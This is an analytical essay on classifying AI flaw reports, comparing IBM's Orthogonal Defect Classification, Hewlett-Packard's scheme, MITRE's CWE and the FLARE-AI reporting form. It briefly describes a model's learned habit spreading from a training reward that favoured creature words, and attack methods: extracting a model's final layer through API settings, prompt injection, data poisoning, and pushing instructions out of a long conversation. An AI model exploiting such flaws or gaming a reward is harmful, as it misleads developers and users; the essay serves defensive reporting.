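# Classifying AI flaw reports by type, trigger, impact and root cause

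## Flaws, incidents and the reports that describe them

An AI flaw report is a structured record of something an AI system did wrong, or that somebody could make it do wrong. A researcher, a user or a company's own tester writes it and sends it to the developer, a coordinating body or a public authority. Most people who handle such reports want to get one problem fixed, whereas people who classify them want to see what many reports have in common. To do this, they answer the same few questions about every report, choosing from a fixed list of answers, and then count the answers. The four main questions are what was wrong in the system (the type), what condition made the problem appear (the trigger), what harm followed or could have followed (the impact), and why the problem existed (the root cause). Software engineers have classified software defects along these lines since the early 1990s.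 People who study AI flaws started much later and do not yet agree on what they are counting.

### Flaws, incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

A flaw is a property or behaviour of an AI system that causes or could cause unwanted results, whether or not anyone has been harmed. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A flaw persists over time, like a loose stair, while an incident happens at a particular time, like a fall on that stair. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when someone trips on the stair but catches the rail.

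*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new reporting system, defines a flaw in much the same way, as conditions or behaviours that make it possible to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be implicit, which matters because no company has a written rule against every bad thing a model might do. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (House Science Committee, 2026), the text of a US bill on flaw reporting, has nearly the same definition and adds that a flaw requires neither malicious intent nor harm.

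A security vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counts a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Hate speech, manipulation and sycophancy (a model's habit of flattering its user) generally count as "behavioral flaws" instead. Transluce generally warns the developer of a vulnerability before publishing and then waits no more than 60 days, but for behavioral flaws it decides case by case. Requiring a fix makes it harder to count vulnerabilities over time, because a problem could change class when somebody finds a remedy, even if the system stays the same.

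Sources disagree more about what counts as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definitions in use fall into two groups. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened, and the Act also requires the harm to be serious. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also counts "near harm". Totals that combine both kinds of source therefore include near misses from only one of them.

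The number of incidents also does not show how many flaws exist. The sample report in Longpre and colleagues' paper describes an outside tester who recovered the final layer of two commercial models by combining two settings in OpenAI's programming interface. One setting shows the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, and the other shifts them. The report mentions no injured user, but it has the label "Real-World Incidents" and a "true" in the entry for real-world harm. The label is defensible because the paper's definition of an incident includes losses and policy violations, though a stricter reader would have recorded a flaw and no incident.

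At the other extreme, one flaw may cause many incidents. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that software for transcribing medical appointments had put a false claim of illegal drug use into a patient's record. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a single incident, number 1695. If the software tends to write down things nobody said, the same flaw may have introduced errors into thousands of records, most of which no patient has checked. The flaw may also affect other products. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how a flaw in one model could recur in dozens of products that share the underlying technology. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether to count such repeated failures as one incident or many is still an open problem.

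Some incidents involve no obvious flaw in the AI. Two of the five entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026 concerned police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track a wife or a girlfriend. The readers presumably worked as their makers intended. If there was a flaw, it was in who could search the records and whether anyone checked those searches.

### Error, fault and failure

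Software engineers have long distinguished between errors, faults and failures, which people conflate in everyday speech. An error is a human mistake, such as a programmer misreading the specification and writing "more than 100" instead of "100 or more". A fault is the resulting defect in the program, in this case one wrong comparison. A failure is the incorrect behavior a user sees when the program runs the faulty code, as when a customer orders exactly 100 units and gets no discount. (Some engineers reserve "error" for a wrong internal state of the running program.) The same fault could cause no failures for years if nobody orders exactly 100 units, or one every day if the shop sells in boxes of 100.

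A report usually begins with the failure because the reporter, like the customer who missed the discount, can see the failure but not the code. The cause is often even harder to see in AI systems. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot tell which version they have, and a problem may no longer be reproducible once the developer has repaired it. When Longpre and colleagues consulted experts on a draft form, academic researchers questioned a section on "responsible factors". The section assumed that reporters could tell whether the training data, the feedback used in training or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) had caused the problem. An outsider often cannot know this about a closed system, and some of the researchers proposed making such entries optional, as a best guess.

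The old vocabulary also fits AI imperfectly. A programmer can point to the line of code that contains a wrong comparison, but usually nobody can locate a language model's tendency to invent facts, which is spread across billions of numbers. A definition that covers both "conditions", which resemble faults, and "behaviors", which resemble failures, avoids this problem because a reporter can describe whichever is visible. However, two reports can then describe the same flaw at different levels. One person might write that an AI medical scribe invented a patient's drug habit, another that it fills unclear audio with likely-sounding text, and a simple count would show two flaws.

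### The AI Flaw Report

Until recently, AI had no standard form for reporting flaws. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people usually either emailed the developer privately and heard no more, or posted the flaw on social media. In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors proposed a standard AI Flaw Report in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They meant it mainly for third-party evaluators, such as researchers and well-meaning hackers who have no contract with the developer.

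In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel explain that the reporter identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates and adds tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw lies in a model's outputs, they recommend that the reporter also state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. This is sensible because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single screenshot cannot show whether the bad output is common or rare. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one model is often present in similar ones.

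FLARE-AI, from Longpre and several of the same co-authors, implements the proposal as working software. Its designers first examined 12 existing forms and schemes. The number of required fields ranged from 4 on one OpenAI form to as many as 20 on the form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In consultations, reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Longpre and colleagues designed them mainly for triage, which means sorting reports by urgency and sending them to the right people. Nobody has yet tested the possible uses in the table's last column on a collection of FLARE-AI reports.

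| What the reporter supplies | Compulsory? | Use in triage | Possible use in later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected system | Yes | Finds the right developer and team | Comparing models and versions |
| Time | Yes | Helps staff find the logs | Trends |
| Yes-or-no answers: has harm occurred, could someone misuse the flaw, does it involve child sexual abuse material | Yes | Sets the route the report takes | Separating incidents from other flaws |
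| Description in free text | Yes | Explains the problem to staff | Type and trigger, once someone has read and coded it |
| Impact categories | Yes | Indicates urgency | Impact |
| Steps to reproduce | No | Lets staff confirm the flaw | Trigger |
| Frequency of the bad output | No | Separates habits from flukes | Comparing how common flaws are |
| Responsible factors | No | Suggests where to look for a repair | Root cause, as an outsider's guess |

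The form is most useful for later analysis of impact. The trigger, if the reporter noticed it, is somewhere in the prose or the steps to reproduce, and the root cause is an optional guess. The form offers a list of flaw types that draws on the Top 10 lists of OWASP, a software-security organisation. In the printed sample, however, the "classification" block contains only the three yes-or-no answers, none of which identifies what was wrong in the system.

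Adoption is still at the demonstration stage. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. At that time, anyone could fill in the form, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. The most substantial link is with the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Its experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities.

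FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. This leaves reporters in control and avoids giving attackers a list of unfixed flaws, but it also means nobody can search FLARE-AI for patterns. Any collection of reports would be held by the organisations that receive them, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors.

H.R. 9333 would fill part of this gap. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, would bring companies, researchers and public bodies together to agree on definitions and taxonomies. It would also set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. Reporting would be voluntary. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, presents the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities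 in their own models, though the bill's text covers flaws of every kind. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, but Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

### Public collections and learning across incidents

For now, outsiders who want to study many cases at once have to use public collections. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which groups reports of harms and near harms under numbered incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans news media for reports of harm from AI. The AIAAIC Repository, which independent researchers developed, covers "incidents and controversies" and, like the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions from the public. All three depend heavily on what is already public, and therefore on what journalists chose to cover. Of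 the five entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026, four were based on news stories and one on a prosecutor's press release.

Developers' own records would look different. A 2025 study of generative-AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. A failure that a monitor catches and an engineer quickly repairs seldom makes the news, but the engineer may record exactly what was wrong and why, which journalists can rarely find out.

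Learning across incidents means finding a recurring condition that no single report reveals, and changing practice because of it. A chart of the year's most common harms doesn't meet this definition if nobody acts on it, and neither does the quick repair of one flaw, though it helps the people affected. Sidhu and colleagues likewise distinguish studying one incident to reconstruct what happened and why from studying many to find recurring contributors. They also point out that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself.

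### An invented example

In this invented example, an online shop has a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model. The shop's software gives the model the refund policy at the start of each conversation. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation exceeds that limit, the software drops the oldest text, starting with the policy. After a very long exchange about a faulty kettle, one customer asks how long the shop accepts returns. The assistant answers that customers have 60 days, although the shop has no such rule. The shop's developer had tested the assistant only in short conversations, where the software never dropped the policy.

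The failure is the sentence about 60 days. The fault is in the software that discards the policy before anything else. The human error is harder to identify. Whoever wrote that software forgot to protect the policy text, and whoever planned the tests left out long conversations. The gap in testing did not create the fault, but it let the fault reach customers. If the customer returns the kettle on day 50 and the shop refuses to pay, that is an incident. If the customer checks the shop's website first and returns the kettle in time, it is a near miss. If all the shop's customers kept their conversations short, the flaw could remain for years without causing an incident or a near miss.

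The customer's report would probably include a screenshot and a date but not the length of the conversation, because the customer has no reason to think it matters. The shop might well respond by adding a line about refunds to the assistant's instructions, but in a long conversation that line would drop out with the rest. Suppose that an airline's assistant also invents a baggage allowance and a phone company's assistant invents a cancellation fee, both late in long conversations. Each company sees one wrong rule and corrects it. Someone who had all three reports and the length of each conversation could see that the assistants go wrong after their instructions drop out, and could advise every developer of such assistants to test long conversations before release.

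## How classified defects can reveal a problem in the process

With only three reports, a careful reader could notice that each assistant went wrong late in a long conversation. A large software project produces hundreds or thousands of defect reports, too many to compare this way. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues proposed a solution in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992), which they had begun to try at IBM. Whoever handled a defect would choose its classes from a few short lists, and an analyst would track how each class's share of defects changed as the project moved from design to testing. If a share departed from its expected course, its class would indicate which part of the process needed attention. Engineers still use the method, known as ODC. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), for instance, uses ODC's types to compare defects in code written by people and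 by AI models.

### Between counting defects and studying each one

IBM already had two ways of learning from defects. One was to plot the total number found against time. When the curve flattens, testers are probably running out of defects to find, and a statistician can estimate from its shape how many remain. These estimates can be quite accurate, but they often come late. Because the method treats all defects alike, a manager whose curve keeps climbing still doesn't know whether to hire testers or redesign the product.

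The other was causal analysis, in which a team that knows the product takes one defect at a time, works out why somebody made the mistake and changes the way people work. Chillarege reports in *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control* that this was very effective at IBM but took a great deal of labour, and likens doing it on a large project to "studying the ocean floor with a microscope".

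In a 1991 study, Chillarege and two co-authors found that the curve of defect counts had an unusual bend in parts of a product with many initialization defects, which affect code that runs early. A program that fails at the start hides defects in code that runs later, so testers find those only after someone has repaired the early ones. The kind of defect therefore affected the count, which suggested that a simple classification could explain a bend that the count alone could not.

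ODC was meant to take little more effort than counting defects. Chillarege and colleagues measured the extra work at between less than a minute and four minutes per defect, after about three hours of training. They intended ODC to guide causal analysis rather than replace it, by showing the causal-analysis team where defects clustered so that it could spend its time there. Classifying a defect therefore never requires anyone to identify its root cause. An analyst infers a weakness from many defects, and people then investigate it.

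### What the classes must satisfy

Chillarege defines a defect as a necessary change to the product, even if nobody has made the change yet. Engineers can usually agree on what has to change, even when they disagree about which event in a chain was the real error.

The 1992 paper sets three requirements for the classes:

- **Orthogonality.** The classes in a field are distinct, so each defect fits only one of them. The name comes from geometry, where independent coordinates together fix the position of a point.
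- **Consistency across phases.** Design reviewers, programmers and testers all use the same classes. If each group had its own list, nobody could follow a class from one phase to the next.
- **Uniformity across products.** The classes do not depend on what a particular product does, so one project can learn from another.

Two further conditions connect the classes to the process. The "necessary condition" is that the classes map to parts of the process, so that they can explain how far the product has progressed. For example, a missing capability points to high-level design, and a timing error points to low-level design. The "sufficient condition" is that the classes together cover everything the analyst wants to draw conclusions about. If no class pointed to the packaging of the finished program, the reports could not reveal a problem there. Chillarege and colleagues accept that nobody can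 guarantee full coverage in advance. IBM's list of defect types grew from five to eight, partly because the first trial had not involved the mechanics of large projects.

Meeting these conditions takes more than sorting defects into groups. *ODC Properties* (Chillarege, 2010) distinguishes a taxonomy, which only describes defects, from a measurement, where the distribution of defects must change in a recognisable way when the process goes wrong.

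### Recording the fix instead of asking for an opinion

Chillarege and colleagues rejected the idea of finding a weak stage by asking the programmer who fixes each defect, "Where was this introduced?" They call schemes based on this question "good opinion surveys" but not measurements. To answer it, the programmer has to guess about work that other people may have done months earlier. The answers also depend on one organisation's names for its stages, so they don't carry over to another, and they mean little if the process is poorly defined or changes midway.

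In ODC, programmers record what they changed, such as adding a missing capability or correcting a starting value. They know this because they have just made the fix. The analyst, not the programmer, then links that type of change to a stage of the process. The disadvantage is that someone has to learn which mix of changes is normal for a given process before they can interpret an abnormal one.

Tian (2007) agrees in *Software Quality Engineering* that deciding where and when a defect arose takes much subjective judgment. The book's example scheme still includes the phase in which the defect arose, so ODC did not end the practice of recording it.

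A record of the fix can also be misleading if the fix doesn't address the real fault. If the shop in the refund example only added a line to the assistant's instructions, the record would show a change of instructions but not the real fault.

### Reading the rise and fall of function defects

In ODC, a "function" defect is a defect in a significant capability that is serious enough to need a formal design change. When a team designs first, then codes, then tests, reviewers should find most function defects while inspecting the high-level design. The share of function defects should fall during reviews of the detailed design and code. It should rise again at function test, when testers check whether each capability works as specified, then drop at system test, when they run the whole product in conditions like a customer's.

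Chillarege and colleagues turned this expectation into an inference tree. At each of the three main stages, the analyst uses thresholds learned from experience to judge whether the share of function defects was high or low, which gives the tree eight paths.

Suppose the number of function defects is high in design review, low in function test and high in system test. Design review is expected to find many of these defects. The low count in function test could mean either that the reviewers had caught nearly everything or that the test was weak. The high count in system test means that function test must have missed many defects, so the design still has problems and the team should overhaul its function test. If the system test count had been low, the analyst would have concluded that the early reviews had probably dealt with the design problems.

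This reasoning assumes that nobody added new capabilities between the two tests. A project may plan to add functions throughout development, in which case late defects are no surprise, as Messmore notes in *Process Metamorphosis in IBM SSD-SSD*, an account of ODC in IBM's storage division. An analyst also has to look at the counts behind the shares. If function defects make up 20 of 100 defects in one test and 20 of 40 in a later one, their share rises from 20% to 50% although their number has not changed.

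In the best-known pilot, function defects rose in both share and number. The researchers studied an operating system component in which testing had uncovered about 800 defects, and divided the testing into four periods of 200 days. Function defects made up 10 to 20% of the defects found in the first period, 25% in the second, 30% in the third and almost half in the last, even though most of the last period was system test, which should find few of them. The last period also produced nearly half of all the defects, so it must have included roughly 200 function defects.

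Managers had noticed that the total number of defects was rising during the last period, but from the total alone they could see no response except adding people. The share of function defects suggested a problem in the design, and Chillarege and colleagues concluded that the team should have reviewed the design again instead of testing harder. A post-mortem partly supported the diagnosis. The project had slipped by several releases, key people had left, new people had revived it, and the requirements had kept changing.

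However, the researchers did this analysis in hindsight. They chose the component because they knew it had been in trouble, and they did not compare it with a healthy project, so the pilot cannot show how often the same pattern would be a false alarm. Chillarege's claim that the data could have given warning well before the surge is doubtful, because the 1992 paper itself concedes that the rise in the third period may have been normal, since function testing was under way. The unmistakable signal came in the last period, when managers were already worried. It might have helped them identify what was wrong, but perhaps not much sooner. A new design review would also have done little about requirements that kept changing.

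The paper's other examples cover only one or two stages, because IBM had introduced ODC just a year earlier and had not yet followed any product from beginning to end. Evidence from companies that used ODC for longer came later.

### Who can fill in which field

The later version of ODC has eight fields, called attributes. *Automating Orthogonal Defect Classification using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Lopes, Agnelo and colleagues, 2019) groups them by when the information becomes available.

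| Field | What it records | When someone can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | What people were doing when they found the defect, such as unit testing | On finding it |
| Trigger | What made the defect show itself | On finding it |
| Impact | The effect on the user | On finding it |
| Target | What somebody corrected, such as code or build scripts | On fixing it |
| Type | The kind of correction | On fixing it |
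| Qualifier | Whether something was missing, incorrect or superfluous | On fixing it |
| Age | When the defect entered the product, for instance during an earlier repair | On fixing it |
| Source | Where the faulty part came from, such as an outside supplier | On fixing it |

The division affects how well software can classify defects. Lopes and colleagues tried to train software to classify 4,096 bug reports from three database systems using only the text of the reports. Type and qualifier were hard to classify because they depend on changes to the code, which the software was not given. They left out age and source because the public records often lacked that information.

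An outsider who reports an AI flaw knows what they typed and what went wrong, so they can supply the trigger and the impact. Only the developer can supply the type and the root cause. A database that relies on outside reports will therefore lack the two fields that are most useful for preventing further flaws.

Ordinary users may not be able to identify even the trigger. At IBM, testers classified the triggers of the defects they found. When customers found a defect, the storage division had the person who fixed it fill in every field, and Chillarege and colleagues expected a customer engineer or an experienced diagnostician to identify the trigger. The customer with the faulty kettle would not have mentioned the length of the conversation. A reporting form would do better to ask that customer for the whole conversation and let someone with training choose the trigger.

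Somebody then has to join the outsider's half of the record to the developer's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes one way the developer's half might leave the company. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, signatories would be asked to send authorities a root cause analysis of each serious incident. That would cover only the worst cases, and sending an analysis to an authority does not make it public.

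### Separate fields or a single tree

Many classifications are a single branching tree, with one place for each report. Suppose a tree for AI flaws first divides reports by the harm that followed. The refund report goes under "financial loss" and then "false statement about terms". Now suppose that in another long conversation the shop's software drops a rule against revealing addresses, and the assistant gives one customer's address to another. This report goes under "privacy". The same fault caused both reports, but they are on different branches, so nobody sees the connection.

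A tree that began with the fault would put the two reports together, but it would scatter reports of privacy harm. Whichever question comes first determines which patterns are easy to see. Separate fields avoid the choice:

| Field | Refund report | Address report |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Software discards the instructions first | Software discards the instructions first |
| Trigger | Conversation exceeds the model's limit | Conversation exceeds the model's limit |
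| Impact | Financial loss | Loss of privacy |
| Root cause | Tests covered only short conversations | Tests covered only short conversations |

Fields also need fewer definitions than a tree. Four fields with six classes each require 24 definitions and can distinguish 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations, while a tree that made the same distinctions would need 1,296 end points. Trees are still useful for leading an inexperienced person through one question at a time, and the classes within a field can branch where analysts need more detail.

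Several AI schemes already classify causes separately from effects. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in software agents built on language models, records each bug's type, root cause, effect and the component where it began. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, some about causes and some about harms. Sidhu and colleagues consider this useful because the taxonomies cover different questions, but they note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Researchers therefore cannot compare causes with harms across all its incidents.

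Two fields are independent if a person can fill in one without first filling in the other, even if the answers are correlated. In *Monitoring and Improving the Quality of ODC Data*, Saraiya, Lohner and Baik examined defects at Motorola, where engineers often disputed that the fields were independent. A trigger called "concurrency", which concerns processes that share resources, accounted for 10% of all defects but 44% of timing defects. This correlation is unsurprising and doesn't invalidate the scheme, though one of the two fields would be redundant if the trigger always determined the type.

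Motorola proposed using the correlation to alert engineers when they chose an unlikely combination. Saraiya and colleagues warn that engineers should not change an answer just because it is unusual. If they did, the most surprising defects would gradually disappear from the team's data.

### What the argument assumes

The case for classifying AI flaw reports in order to improve how people build AI rests on five premises:

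1. People assign the classes consistently.
2. The classes map to something that somebody can change.
3. Analysts know roughly what distribution to expect.
4. The reports are comparable with one another.
5. Somebody acts when the distribution departs from what they expected.

A single company can at least try to arrange all of this, but AI flaw reporting involves many companies and many kinds of reporter, and there is an objection to each premise.

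Classifying defects consistently was difficult even at IBM. In the storage division, some programmers took the impact "usability" to mean that the product worked at all, when ODC meant that it was easy to use. The division had to write guides with local examples. AI categories overlap more, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. For example, the two descriptions of the medical scribe's flaw could put it in different classes. Only studies in which several people classify the same reports can show how much this matters.

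A defect's class may not show what to change, because a model's bad behaviour can come from any of several sources, from its training data to the software around it. A developer may also block the behaviour with a filter and never find out which source was responsible. "Added a filter" would then be an accurate record of the fix, but it would not show the earlier stage where the problem began. This is less of a problem for the ordinary software in an AI product. *When Agents Fail* has a class for parsing bugs, in which the surrounding program cannot read the model's output, and a programmer can go straight to the component responsible. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing failures of AI in hospitals, makes the corrective action one of its four parts, along with the trigger, the mechanism and the effect on care. Reviewers who use it have to name something to change,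 though they could still choose the wrong thing.

The expected distribution is the hardest premise to satisfy. ODC bases its expectations on the order of the work. Function defects should be rare by system test because people finished the design long before. AI training has no such settled stages. A developer may change the mix of data, add another round of training on human feedback, rewrite the instructions after release or return to an earlier version, and the next model may follow a different sequence. Suppose 30% of the flaws people report in a new model are invented facts. Nobody has a calibrated baseline to show whether 30% is high, let alone which stage caused it.

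Experience might eventually provide a baseline, and Tian lists historical data among the things ODC needs. But AI changes so quickly that old data is hard to use. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on techniques that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now place most incidents under "other". If the scheme's owners revise its classes, they can no longer compare new reports with old ones.

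Chillarege and colleagues partly made up for the lack of a baseline by following trends until calibration was complete. This helps less with AI, because analysts need to know which way a trend should go before they can call it healthy, and at IBM they knew this from the order of the stages. The storage division's practice is more promising. Before work began, each project predicted how much effort each stage would take and which triggers would reveal defects there. The ODC team used these predictions to derive an expected "signature", adjusted it for the difficulty of the product and later compared it with the data. An AI developer could do the same. However, a mismatch might only mean that the prediction was poor, and Messmore warns that projects have to update their predictions whenever the plan changes.

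Comparing the triggers of defects found before and after release requires no theory of training. Chillarege and colleagues held that the defects customers find should have similar triggers to those found in system test, because a large difference suggests a gap in the tests. Every released AI product has both stages, so the same comparison can be made for AI. In the refund example, long conversations would appear among the triggers only after release. Triggers may therefore be able to reveal a problem in AI testing well before defect types can reveal one in training.

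AI flaw reports are hard to compare because they come from whoever chooses to send them, whereas IBM's analysts knew which reviews and tests had produced their defects. A closer parallel is aviation, where NASA has long collected voluntary reports of safety problems. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA states that these reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur overall or to establish a stable trend. AI reports have the same weakness. If the share of privacy flaws doubles, models may have become worse at protecting privacy, or one privacy group may have started sending reports. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave further details to free text, although developers also need to know the version and whether the person used a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Voluntary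 reports can still show that a flaw exists and that it recurs under certain conditions.

A developer can change its own product but may see only its own reports, and the people who could see a pattern across companies usually cannot change the products. Even within one company, classifying defects may not lead to action. Saraiya and colleagues found that Motorola's engineers lost interest in classification when they saw no meaningful action result from it. Poorly trained engineers also produced incorrect data, and the meaningless results did not show managers the benefits they had expected. By the time anyone questioned the classes, the engineers had often moved on to the next release and had no reason to correct them.

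## Type: what was wrong in the system

In *A Framework to Evaluate Defect Taxonomies*, Vallespir, Grazioli and Herbert compared six well-known schemes for classifying software defects and found that type was the only attribute all six had in common. In the refund example, the type is that the software discards the shop's policy before anything else.

Lists of AI flaws often mix types with symptoms, causes and attacks. A symptom is what somebody observes, such as the invented 60-day rule. A cause explains why the fault was there or why it stayed. In this case, the shop tested only short conversations. An attack technique is what an outsider does to exploit a flaw, such as pasting in pages of text to push the policy out of the conversation. The type is the same whether the customer did this deliberately or simply wrote a lot about a kettle.

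### How security separates weaknesses from attacks

Computer security has separate public lists of weaknesses, vulnerabilities and attacks. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, describes over 900 kinds of weakness, such as a missing check on whether a user has logged in. A CVE identifier refers to one vulnerability in a particular product. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that one CWE entry can apply to many CVE records. MITRE also points readers to CAPEC, a separate list of attack methods. An analyst can therefore count CVE records by CWE entry to see which weaknesses developers keep introducing, regardless of how attackers exploit them.

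Vulnerability descriptions often make the weakness hard to identify. A sample description in MITRE's *CVE CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* has three parts. The weakness is that the program looks up whatever record a user names without checking whether the user may see it. The prerequisite is an attacker who has not logged in. The technical impact is that this attacker can read sensitive data and run commands as an administrator. Phrases like "bypass authorization" sound like weaknesses but describe the result of one. MITRE calls finding the right CWE entry "root cause mapping", but most entries describe what is wrong in the product rather than why its developer let it happen.

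CWE entries range from very abstract to technology-specific. MITRE advises analysts to use the two most specific levels where they can, and it marks some entries as unsuitable for classifying real vulnerabilities. A broad entry may be correct but give a developer no idea what to change. MITRE acknowledges that the field does not yet map vulnerabilities to CWE entries accurately at scale.

AI lists are less strict about keeping attacks, causes and harms apart. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). AVID sorts problems by effect, under security, ethics or performance, and also by stage of development, from understanding the business to deployment. But its effects include "data poisoning", which is an attack, "insufficient training data", which is a cause, and "physical safety",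 which concerns harm. "Concept drift", a change in the pattern that a model has learned to predict, is an effect in AVID but a cause of failure in GMF, one of the taxonomies that the AI Incident Database hosts.

In one AVID report, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]". The report's labels are ethics, bias, group fairness and deployment. The bias presumably entered during training, so "deployment" seems to record when somebody noticed it rather than when the developer could have prevented it.

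OWASP's AI Security and Privacy Guide is mainly a list of attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues say it covers common attack types, such as poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model), and recommended defences. OWASP's older Top Ten for web applications covers broad risks and links each category to specific CWE entries. Someone who can choose only from a list of attacks cannot classify the refund report well, because it did not involve an attack.

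Even a list of defects can include attacks. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies what can go wrong in prompts, the text that instructs a language model. One of its defects is "malicious prompt injection", in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads. The flaw in the system is often that nothing separates the developer's instructions from the user's text. The taxonomy lists that too, as "lack of role separation", so one report could fit both classes.

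### The eight types in ODC

In ODC the correction decides the type, and the programmer has eight types to choose from.

| Type | What the programmer corrects | Stage the type points to |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, a major interface or a global data structure, through a formal design change | High-level design |
| Interface | How one part of the program communicates with another part or with a device | Low-level design |
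| Checking | Missing or faulty validation of data before the program uses it | Low-level design or code |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as a wrong starting value | Code |
| Timing/serialization | How the program manages shared or real-time resources | Low-level design |
| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in code libraries, version control or the management of changes | Library tools |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes | Publications |
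| Algorithm | An inefficient or incorrect procedure that needs no design change | Low-level design |

Chillarege and colleagues argued that this works because a given style of programming allows only a limited number of distinct ways to fix a defect. The types also followed understandable patterns in two IBM database products. Late in a product's life, customers mostly encountered assignment and checking defects, which usually involve a few lines that ignore a condition or set a wrong value. The older database had a smaller share of function defects.

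The boundaries are less clear in individual cases. The programmer who wrote "more than 100" instead of "100 or more" made a mistake in a condition, which suggests a checking defect, but the condition calculates a discount and does not validate anything, which suggests an algorithm defect. The type can also depend on how extensive the repair is. The refund defect is an algorithm defect if the shop rewrites the rule for choosing which text to drop, but a function defect if it redesigns how the whole product stores instructions.

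### Hewlett-Packard's origin, type and mode

Hewlett-Packard's Software Metrics Council developed a different scheme in 1986. Its first field, origin, records the earliest activity in which somebody could have prevented the defect, such as specification, design or code. The type names the area responsible within that origin, such as data definition or error checking for design, and logic or computation for code. The mode is "missing", "unclear", "wrong", "changed" or "better way". Unlike in ODC, the fields are not independent, because the choice of origin limits the available types.

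ODC has no counterpart to the mode "unclear", since a computer executes even badly written code in one definite way. The mode suits AI better. The prompt "Make it better", an example from Tian and colleagues, contains no false statement and gives the model enough to produce an answer, but the model has to guess what the user wants.

*A Comparison of IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification to Hewlett Packard's Defect Origins* (Huber, 1999) applies both schemes to the software inside a LaserJet printer. In a three-hour workshop, 22 engineers used ODC to classify 93 serious defects, and about 86% of the corrections were in the code. Under the Hewlett-Packard scheme, 63% of 85 defects from the same set originated in design.

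These results are compatible, since a programmer may repair in the code a defect that a better design would have prevented. But they suggest different actions. The ODC result draws attention to the code, while Hewlett-Packard's suggests measures such as checklists for designing data structures. Huber reports that the sponsor expected to change very little in response to the ODC results.

The comparison favours Hewlett-Packard's scheme more than it should. Huber worked there and had long helped teams use it. ODC's inferences also depend on how the distribution changes over time, which a single workshop cannot show. Answering "where could somebody have prevented this?" requires the same kind of judgment as answering "where was this introduced?", which Chillarege and colleagues rejected as a survey of opinions.

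### When several fixes suppress the same behaviour

An AI developer who adds a filter, retrains the model or changes its instructions may never learn what was wrong.

OpenAI's models provide a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit was concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Investigators compared outputs from training and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they examined, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of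 the model's outputs as training data.

OpenAI made four corrections. It retired the personality, removed the reward, filtered creature words out of training data and added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in its coding tool, Codex. GPT-5.5 needed the instruction because its training had begun before anyone found the source of the habit. If the correction decided the type, this flaw would have up to four types. Different flaws could also end up with the same type, because a developer can add an instruction against almost any behaviour. A class called "instruction added" would group the goblin habit with invented refund rules and leaked addresses.

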